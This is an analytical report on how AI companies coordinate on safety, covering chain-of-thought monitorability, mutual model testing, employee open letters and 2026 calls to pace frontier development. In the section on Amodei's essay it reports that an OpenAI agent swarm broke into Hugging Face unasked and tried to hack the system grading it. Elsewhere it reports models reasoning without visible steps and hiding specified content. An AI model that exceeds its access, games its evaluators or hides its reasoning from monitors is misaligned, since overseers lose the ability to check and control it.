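Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, and Pachocki both coauthored the 2025 paper, but they reacted very differently to the reports about Astra. Greenblatt thought that the change, if confirmed, might be the worst setback yet for AI safety and security, as Hashim reports. Pachocki said that OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable, according to Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, and warned against "a race into unmonitorability", according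 to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. The 2025 paper can't settle whether OpenAI broke the norm, because it doesn't define how much loss is acceptable.

There is less evidence about how far other companies have followed the paper. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 5, 2026) urged all frontier developers to publish figures showing how their models' ability to reason without writing out the steps changes as pretraining improves. OpenAI had already done so. Anthropic had published scores for how well its models predict text, which is only half of that comparison. A company that discloses more than its rivals can easily look more careless, which gives each company a reason to wait for the others.

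Outside testing reduces this problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), Astra could solve, without writing out any working, competition math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could manage only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. AISI had no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

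AISI could therefore notice a sharp decline, provided that companies keep giving it access. The EU's AI Office should also learn of one, since Constantin reports that the EU's code of practice has companies report to it what the paper requested. Users are less likely to notice. The 2025 paper made no recommendation on showing them the chain of thought, because companies might then train models to make it look safe, which would make it less useful to monitors.

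The paper sets no penalty, but losing monitorability still harms a company. Wang and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, the company's evidence-based arguments that its work is safe enough to continue, so OpenAI would need other evidence to replace it. *Astra is hard to monitor* expresses doubt that OpenAI has a promising substitute yet, and predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job within a year. If that is right, the norm can at best give developers time to find other methods.

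### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the companies checked whether the models tended to make up facts and whether they were misaligned, meaning that they did not do what their developers wanted.

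According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found that o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, was better aligned than Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable to simulated misuse.

Anthropic's praise for o3 is easier to believe than its criticism of the other two models, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to flatter a competitor. A company that tests a rival's product has the expertise to find faults but also a motive to exaggerate them. Mutual testing gives the company a reason to be fair, because the rival is about to publish a report on its product. The companies posted their results on the same day, August 27, so neither had to go first and hope the other would follow, as one of Hume's two farmers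 must.

Each company risked some bad publicity, but probably not much else. Its rival could already use the models as a customer, and the tests revealed nothing about unreleased systems or about who was ahead. But testing only released models also made the exercise less useful, because the results came too late to affect the decision to release them.

If one company had published an unfair report, the other would have noticed at once and could have responded with its own data. It would have had more trouble proving that its rival had used what it learned to build a better product. In either case, the main penalty would have been the end of the cooperation, which matters only if both sides expect to test each other again. Neither company appears to have published a second round by December 2026, but they had not promised one, so outsiders could not accuse them of breaking a promise.

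### What members of the Frontier Model Forum share

The Frontier Model Forum gives AI developers a permanent way to exchange safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. It has published technical reports on how to test for dangerous capabilities and apply safeguards, and it helped create a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

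Members have good reason to share some of this information. A way around the safeguards on one company's model may also work on the others, so an early warning helps everyone and reveals little about how a company builds its models. News of a dangerous new capability is more awkward to share because it also shows rivals how far a company has got. In Armstrong and colleagues' game-theoretic model, teams that learn they are in a close race take fewer precautions.

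The Forum relies on what its members choose to share, unlike INPO, which inspects its members. If a company hid a flaw, the others would find out only if the flaw came to light later, along with evidence that the company had known about it. The company would then lose some of its rivals' trust, and they might tell it less in future.

### What the cryptography statement restricted

In their joint statement of December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models in recent months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government, which called on December 2 for a faster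 move to those standards.

The companies announced several restrictions:

- They had limited access to the findings.
- They would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.
- They had tightened security around their most capable models.
- They were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

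Both will also move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

The researchers did not announce a pause in the research, although The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked for one. They kept working and hid what they found, like the American physicists who withheld their fission results in 1940. They argued that testing models before release shows what they can do, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

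Anthropic had been more open about attacks that did not endanger systems in use. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. On November 30, Anthropic published research on lattice-based cryptography, one of the foundations of post-quantum encryption. It seems to publish attacks unless people still depend on the systems they break.

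Researchers who keep their discoveries secret usually lose credit for them. The joint statement reduces this loss by crediting both companies. Neither company will say exactly when it made its discoveries, so it is hard for either to claim to have been first.

### Goldwasser's case against slowing the research

The statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honor. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that people can trust a cryptographic system only if it has survived serious attempts to break it. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI companies, so she thinks a pause by legitimate researchers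 would not stop their adversaries. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately at about the same time, which supports her second argument. But a pause could still delay a discovery that it can't prevent. The companies rely on delay when they withhold their methods, because withholding them helps only if others need time to find the same attacks. Pausing the research might also delay the next attack, although defenders would learn about the next weakness later too.

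Her case is strong in cryptography because defenders already have replacement standards and can use what researchers find to decide which systems they need to replace first. The case for continuing is weaker when researchers discover a danger that nobody knows how to fix, as they might with a more capable AI model.

If either company published its methods, everyone would notice immediately. The company would endanger its own systems until it had replaced their cryptography, and would lose the trust of the government agencies it has been consulting. A leak or theft, however, could go unnoticed until someone used the attack. Outsiders can test whether the companies' commercial models refuse to help with such attacks, but they mostly have to trust what the companies say about their internal models.

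## Open letters signed by AI company employees

Employees of rival AI companies can act together without waiting for their employers to agree. They usually do so through open letters. The largest so far, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on July 28, 2026, and more than 1,300 people signed it within a week.

### What a public letter can do

A public letter makes the signatories' views common knowledge, whereas outsiders learn nothing from a private agreement between companies, and most of the companies' staff may never hear of it. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the signatories' comments on one such letter the day it appeared. In one comment, Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and the various companies see that the others also think they need to slow down.

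Signing with others is also safer than speaking alone. Suppose a company would punish at most five critics, because losing more staff would hurt it too much. Each signer's risk would then be at most 50 percent if ten employees signed a letter, and at most 1 percent if 500 did. Organizers can reduce the risk further by collecting names privately and publishing them all at once, so that nobody has to go first.

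A letter can also help leaders justify what they already want to do. A chief executive who wants to spend more on safety can tell investors that employees are demanding it, and politicians can use a letter in the same way. One reader of Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, commented that policymakers don't know what is important, so credible public signals let them do things they otherwise could not.

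### Earlier letters and what came of them

In April 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, although it dropped that pledge in 2025. The employees' demand was narrow, and Google needed people like them to do the work.

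Two letters from 2023 show how much a letter's demands affect who signs it. In March, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. In May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, without asking for any restrictions. The leaders of all the major AI companies signed this statement, which committed them to no action, and went on building more powerful models. The center's AI Safety Newsletter counts the statement among the forerunners of a 2025 letter that demanded a ban on superintelligence and attracted more than 50,000 signatures.

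In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the open letter "Right to Warn", six of them anonymously, as The Hill reported. They asked AI companies not to use contracts that forbid criticism over risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found few specific accusations in the letter, perhaps because such contracts prevented the employees from saying more.

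OpenAI had in effect made departing employees choose between keeping their vested equity and remaining free to criticize the company, according to NBC Los Angeles. It released them from these terms in May, after the news site Vox exposed the practice, so the June letter cannot have caused the change. But the employees' warning did reach Congress, where Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited press coverage of it when they wrote to Altman.

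In early 2026, nearly 100 OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting the limits that Anthropic, a rival, had set on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon had failed because the company would not give up those limits. According to Hvylya, which cites The Atlantic, the letter emerged hours after Altman had announced OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon, too late to stop it.

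### What *Pacing the Frontier* requested

Employees at AI companies already had reasons to worry in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

A week later, *Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It said that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow down the whole field. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

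The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause. Some journalists missed the distinction. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow the pace of development. This kind of mistake can mislead companies as well as the public, because a company that thinks its rivals' staff want to slow down immediately will overestimate how ready those rivals are to hold back.

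Mowshowitz considers the wording masterful because people could sign the letter without believing that a slowdown was already necessary or endorsing a particular view of the danger. "Pacing" also sounded milder than "pause" or "shutdown". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the letter was progress but much too soft. Soares wanted it to refer to an option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with him about the danger but thought that many fewer people would have signed if the letter had used the word "stop".

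Soares and Mowshowitz also disagreed about a phrase that described the request as "building on work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Soares took it as a pretense that the companies had matters under control, and Mowshowitz as a pitch to the White House. Mowshowitz's reading is plausible, since the Trump administration had just spent two months restricting new models. Nolan reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6.

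The mild wording made a signature weaker evidence of what a company would do. Suppose a firm in the assurance game thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold back, but needs to be two-thirds confident before it will hold back too. Then the rival's chief scientist signs the letter. If 90 percent of chief scientists at cautious firms would sign, and 60 percent of those at racing firms, the firm's confidence rises to 69 percent and it holds back. But if 80 percent of those at racing firms would sign, its confidence rises only to 63 percent and it keeps racing. These numbers are invented, but the second case is probably more realistic, because a racing firm loses very little when its chief scientist requests tools that somebody else might build later.

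### Who signed and who helped with the text

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day. According to akrolsmir, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, which leaves 18 from other companies. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) mentions two smaller developers, Thinking Machines and Inherent. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's company was the only conspicuous absence. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the total had risen to 1,324 by early August.

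The many senior signatories included Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI division and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left. Their signatures must have made junior staff feel safer signing, particularly at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed. Even so, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the first day's total, signed anonymously.

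Most employees did not sign. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared each company's signatures on the first evening with its number of staff on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. These shares are rough, partly because some of the signatories he counted for Google DeepMind worked in other parts of Google. Employees who did not sign were not necessarily opposed, since some may not have heard of the letter or may have been afraid to sign.

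The letter was also less independent of the companies than its list of names suggests. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. But Axios reported that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the language, though he didn't specify which words. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within a day. Their support gave the request more weight in Washington, but it makes the letter weaker evidence that employees were pushing the companies to go further than the companies wanted.

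Meta's leaders were divided. On the day its chief scientist signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A rival would have been wrong to take the signature as a sign of Meta's plans.

### How far the signatories disagreed

Seventy people added comments on the first day. They all supported developing the tools but often disagreed about when and how to use them.

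| Question | One signatory's view | Another signatory's view |
|---|---|---|
| **Is a slowdown urgent?** | David Clyde of OpenAI is afraid of every path he can see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future | Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the present pace is dangerous yet |
| **Could slowing down do harm?** | Luke Bennett of Anthropic sees nothing to lose if everyone slows down together | Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a careless attempt could do more harm than good |
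| **Who should act first?** | John Schulman of Thinking Machines wants companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved | Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now, because the risks are too serious for voluntary promises |
| **What about China?** | Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance | Michael Thiessen of Google wants to work with China, which he says has shown a desire to collaborate |
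| **What does slowing down mean?** | Leo Gao of OpenAI wants to slow the race itself to gain time | Grace Atwood of Anthropic wants to move more effort into safety research without reducing the pace of research |

People who write comments may have stronger opinions than those who only sign, so the table may exaggerate the disagreement. But an actual plan would have to address these questions, and some signatories would probably oppose that plan. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing means. "Pacing" could mean something different to each signatory, like "most of the work" in the earlier example of two developers.

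Despite this, the letter could help "establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", which Schulman gave as his reason for signing. An employee who suggests planning for a slowdown no longer has to wonder whether anyone else at the company takes the idea seriously, although the letter does not make it common knowledge that everyone is ready to slow down.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

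Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, signed on the first day. Six weeks later, on September 8, he announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

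Someone who resigns gives up much more than someone who signs a letter, so a resignation is better evidence of what a person believes. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and argued that he therefore had nothing to gain by inflating the company's value. He still had a financial interest in AI because he held equity in OpenAI. Other researchers had left over safety too. Steven Adler, for example, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, called the race a "very risky gamble" in January 2025, according to Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. Mills points out that the researchers who left earlier had worked for years, so their stock had presumably vested.

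Coxon's evidence was weaker than some of the headlines implied. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried about what pressure would do in future. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead. That fits Grace's argument that belief in a race can help cause one.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had also signed the letter, publicly supported Coxon but kept his job. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger's reply may have encouraged others by showing that a senior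 employee could say this openly without leaving. He also kept his influence over Anthropic's safety work, while Coxon traded influence within the company for a much larger public audience.

Employees' threats to quit may not remain powerful for long. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the board brought Altman back, and the board did so within days. The company could not have replaced them. But Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he no longer writes code and that Claude runs experiments for him from high-level instructions. If AI takes over more of this work, companies will lose less when researchers resign. Mowshowitz expects AI employees to lose leverage over time and urges them to speak up while they still have it.

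### Objections and the signatories' answers

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky responded to the letter: "It is their company. They could just stop." Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic had already given the usual reply in his comment: "We can't do this unless everyone does." The experts Nolan interviewed said companies turn to a government because it could verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

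This only partly answers Sinofsky. The biologists behind the 1974 Berg letter put off their own experiments when they asked others to, while the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* promised nothing. Their companies could each have publicly promised to slow down if the others did, as Schulman's comment encouraged. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, also thinks all the companies underinvest in safety so badly that each would benefit from moving resources into it, whatever its rivals did. Junior employees have a better excuse than executives because they don't make these decisions.

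The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signatories had asked for an international effort partly because of this concern. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China could begin without other countries, and Dawn Song of Meta wanted any arrangement to be international and measurable. But at least 1,116 of the first 1,134 signatories worked for four American companies, so the letter is weak evidence of whether researchers at Chinese companies would support a slowdown.

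Other critics suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies help write rules that keep out new ones. The Next Web describes this as an unproven accusation. Some signatories shared the concern. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted because he firmly opposes regulatory capture, and Luke Drago of Thinking Machines signed partly because he wanted mechanisms that would not let one actor "own the future".

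The companies' other positions that week offer mixed evidence. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI had just signed a letter in favor of open-weight models, which help small competitors. Anthropic, which supplied nearly half of the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, had not. Amodei instead called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build such models. These measures might protect the public, Anthropic's lead, or both. *Pacing the Frontier* contained no rule that could exclude anyone, so the risk of capture depends on how a government responds to its request.

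The signatories also had a financial interest in being believed, because a warning that AI will soon be immensely powerful can sound like an advertisement to investors. But a real slowdown could reduce the value of their shares. Most of them probably wanted progress to continue. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a later reply to critics, argues that most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents do, and mainly want to prevent a far more extreme acceleration.

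### What changed after the letters

The Project Maven letter had the clearest result of these letters, because Google gave up the contract its employees objected to. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for something only governments could provide, which made success less likely and harder to trace. One of Mowshowitz's readers compared it to physicists' letters against nuclear weapons, which had little political influence even though the physicists had built the technology.

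The letter's most direct result was that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly endorsed the idea of pacing. Three weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing", though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The letter probably helped the word spread, but OpenAI gave other reasons when it paused some training in August.

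Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace in September, the same month Coxon resigned, and the other chief executives replied that month. The letter may have helped by showing executives that many of their staff would support them. But the executives had seen the same models and security failures as their employees, and might have spoken out anyway.

The signatories had less success with the government they had addressed. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that in late September, two months after they published their request, Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is".

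## The chief executives' call in September 2026 to slow down

Weeks before Anthropic employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the company published the terms on which it expected to slow down. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan for the whole industry, and leaders of three rival laboratories endorsed it the same day.

### Anthropic's terms in June

On June 4, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or slow the development of frontier models, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. They wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that if the means to verify a slowdown existed, Anthropic expected it would slow down or temporarily pause, provided other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought a credible pause would need three things:

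- Several well-funded developers, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped.
- The agreement would have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

Favaro and Clark took arms control as their model but expected AI to be harder. A training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. Governments also took decades to develop the inspections and trust behind nuclear treaties. Favaro and Clark wrote that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who was in front.

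Favaro and Clark supported their warning with figures from inside Anthropic, where a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They cautioned that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, since it measured quantity rather than quality. They also noted that speeding up one part of a process shifts the bottleneck to the others. If AI did 80 percent of the work of research ten times faster and the other 20 percent took as long as before, the whole job would take 28 percent of the time, making research about 3.6 times faster. A company that reports its coding speed will therefore seem to be accelerating much more than one that reports its overall progress.

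Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*) that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei seemed to want to go "full speed ahead". Anthropic risked little by making the offer, because nobody could yet meet its conditions. It said only what it expected to do, which is weaker than a promise. But rivals learned what they would have to provide.

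### Amodei's three steps

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the system that was grading their performance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as badly behaved could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors.

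OpenAI had published similar concerns six days earlier in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had an automated "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI still aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but said it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. It also admitted that it did not yet know how to get all the way there safely, as Fortune (2026) reported.

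Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when an open letter first called for a pause. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling more powerful ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, researchers were learning a great deal from models about what goes wrong, and an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

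His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | Anthropic's position in September |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Each frontier developer | Committed to it alone, and asked governments to require it of rivals |
| **Coordination within democracies** | Frontier developers, with government support | Proposed common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
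| **Global coordination** | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Proposed it as far as the parties can verify compliance |

Embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished products. Huamani and Chan report that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He puts them first because they could verify any later promise about speed.

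For the third step, he ranked possible agreements from the easiest to the hardest:

- Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons.
- They could agree to test models for dangerous abilities before release, perhaps through a global standards body.
- They could set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.
- They could substantially limit the overall rate of AI development, or even pause it.

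### Why the lead over China limits a slowdown

Amodei accepts that American companies cannot slow down indefinitely by themselves. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, he writes that the lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, limits how much democracies can slow down. If democracies slow by more than this lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how tight this limit is. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese developers continue as before. The Americans lose half a month of their lead every month, so it lasts a year. In that year they make six months' worth of progress, which puts them six months behind where they would otherwise have been. At three-quarters speed the lead lasts two years, but the total delay is still six months. Whatever speed they choose, the Americans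 cannot delay the frontier by more than their initial lead.

The "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for would therefore require a lead at least that long, unless China slows down too. The calculation assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers make some of their progress by copying American models, they would slow down when the Americans did, and the same lead would allow a longer delay.

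A bigger lead would also leave more room to slow down. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. In his November essay, Amodei says the United States should seek an understanding with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". These aims partly conflict, because export controls may lengthen the American lead but also give Chinese leaders reason to suspect that a proposal to slow down is another way of keeping them behind.

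### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed

Amodei published his September essay on a Saturday morning. Berkowitz gives the times at which the others responded.

| Time on September 12 (US Eastern) | Who | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| **10 a.m.** | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Published the essay |
| **About 11 a.m.** | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | Quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right" |
| **12:30 p.m.** | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" |
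| **7 p.m.** | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct and said the details needed working through |

These statements did not amount to an agreement, because the four exchanged no promises and named no speed, date or test. Musk did not say which of the three steps he supported. His post surprised many people because he had stayed out of the industry's recent calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Hassabis endorsed a direction, but as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, he doesn't have the final say over Alphabet's spending. Nobody from Meta or any Chinese developer was among the four.

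Altman went further than the other two. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to Huamani and Chan. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying a huge stock offering is a real sacrifice, although OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

The essay did provide a focal point for the first step. If four executives each had to name a safety measure the others would probably accept, embedded evaluators would now be the obvious choice, because Amodei had described them in detail and committed his own company to them. But his plan contained no equally obvious number for how fast to go. Altman said progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Outsiders cannot check this, because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI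 would otherwise have gone.

Companies later discussed specific limits. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three proposals the industry had considered. It predicted that OpenAI would find it difficult to pace its own technology, and that getting every frontier developer to agree on a joint approach would be even harder.

### Objections to the plan

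The most common objection concerned China. Four days before Amodei published his essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI. David Sacks, a former Trump official, and others argued that slowing down would let adversaries without such qualms catch up. Berkowitz found no sign that anyone in China was having a similar change of heart.

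Amodei replies that slowing recursive self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares such a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other. This is a good argument for an agreement that both countries sign, but it doesn't address Bessent's worry about what happens if only one of them slows down. For that case, Amodei says only that the United States should slow down by less than its lead.

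Sacks also suspected the companies' motives. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, and wrote that if they did not, their call would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Altman had a partial answer, since he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had pointed out days earlier that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company can sincerely support voluntary evaluators while opposing mandatory ones, but it remains free to dismiss the voluntary ones.

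Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to who would write the rules. He wrote that Amodei's plan would let "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" decide how fast the technology should advance. He thought the rules for such an important technology could not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with these companies and could be hurt by their standards, but his point still holds. Smaller firms had the same complaint about the DNA suppliers in the IGSC, which wrote their protocol in secret.

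Amodei gives a partial answer in his essay, where he writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate. His November proposals would also have legislators set the rules. But common standards could come years before legislation, and until then the companies would be deciding for everyone else.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute thought a slowdown was possible in theory, but called the necessary coordination between companies and countries "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggested that governments could instead hold AI companies responsible for the risks they create, or limit data centers' access to electricity and water. Either measure would give companies a reason to slow down whether or not they trusted one another. Her objection is strongest against Amodei's third step and weaker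 against admitting evaluators, which a company can do without anyone else's cooperation.

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution questioned how much such evaluators would achieve. She said independent auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies make their commitments firm and public. She also thought regulation would have less force until researchers developed scientifically valid ways to test and measure models.

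### What an evaluator could report about Anthropic

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House Accord had encouraged similar steps across the industry. METR, an outside organization, had already had unusual access to the company. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

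Anthropic let METR publish this conclusion but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR said that much of this material could be interpreted in more than one way.

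Data that shows whether a company is keeping its word can also help its rivals go faster, as in the formal models of races. An evaluator can avoid this by publishing only a verdict, but readers then have to trust the evaluator, so its independence matters. METR relies on donations and does not accept payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

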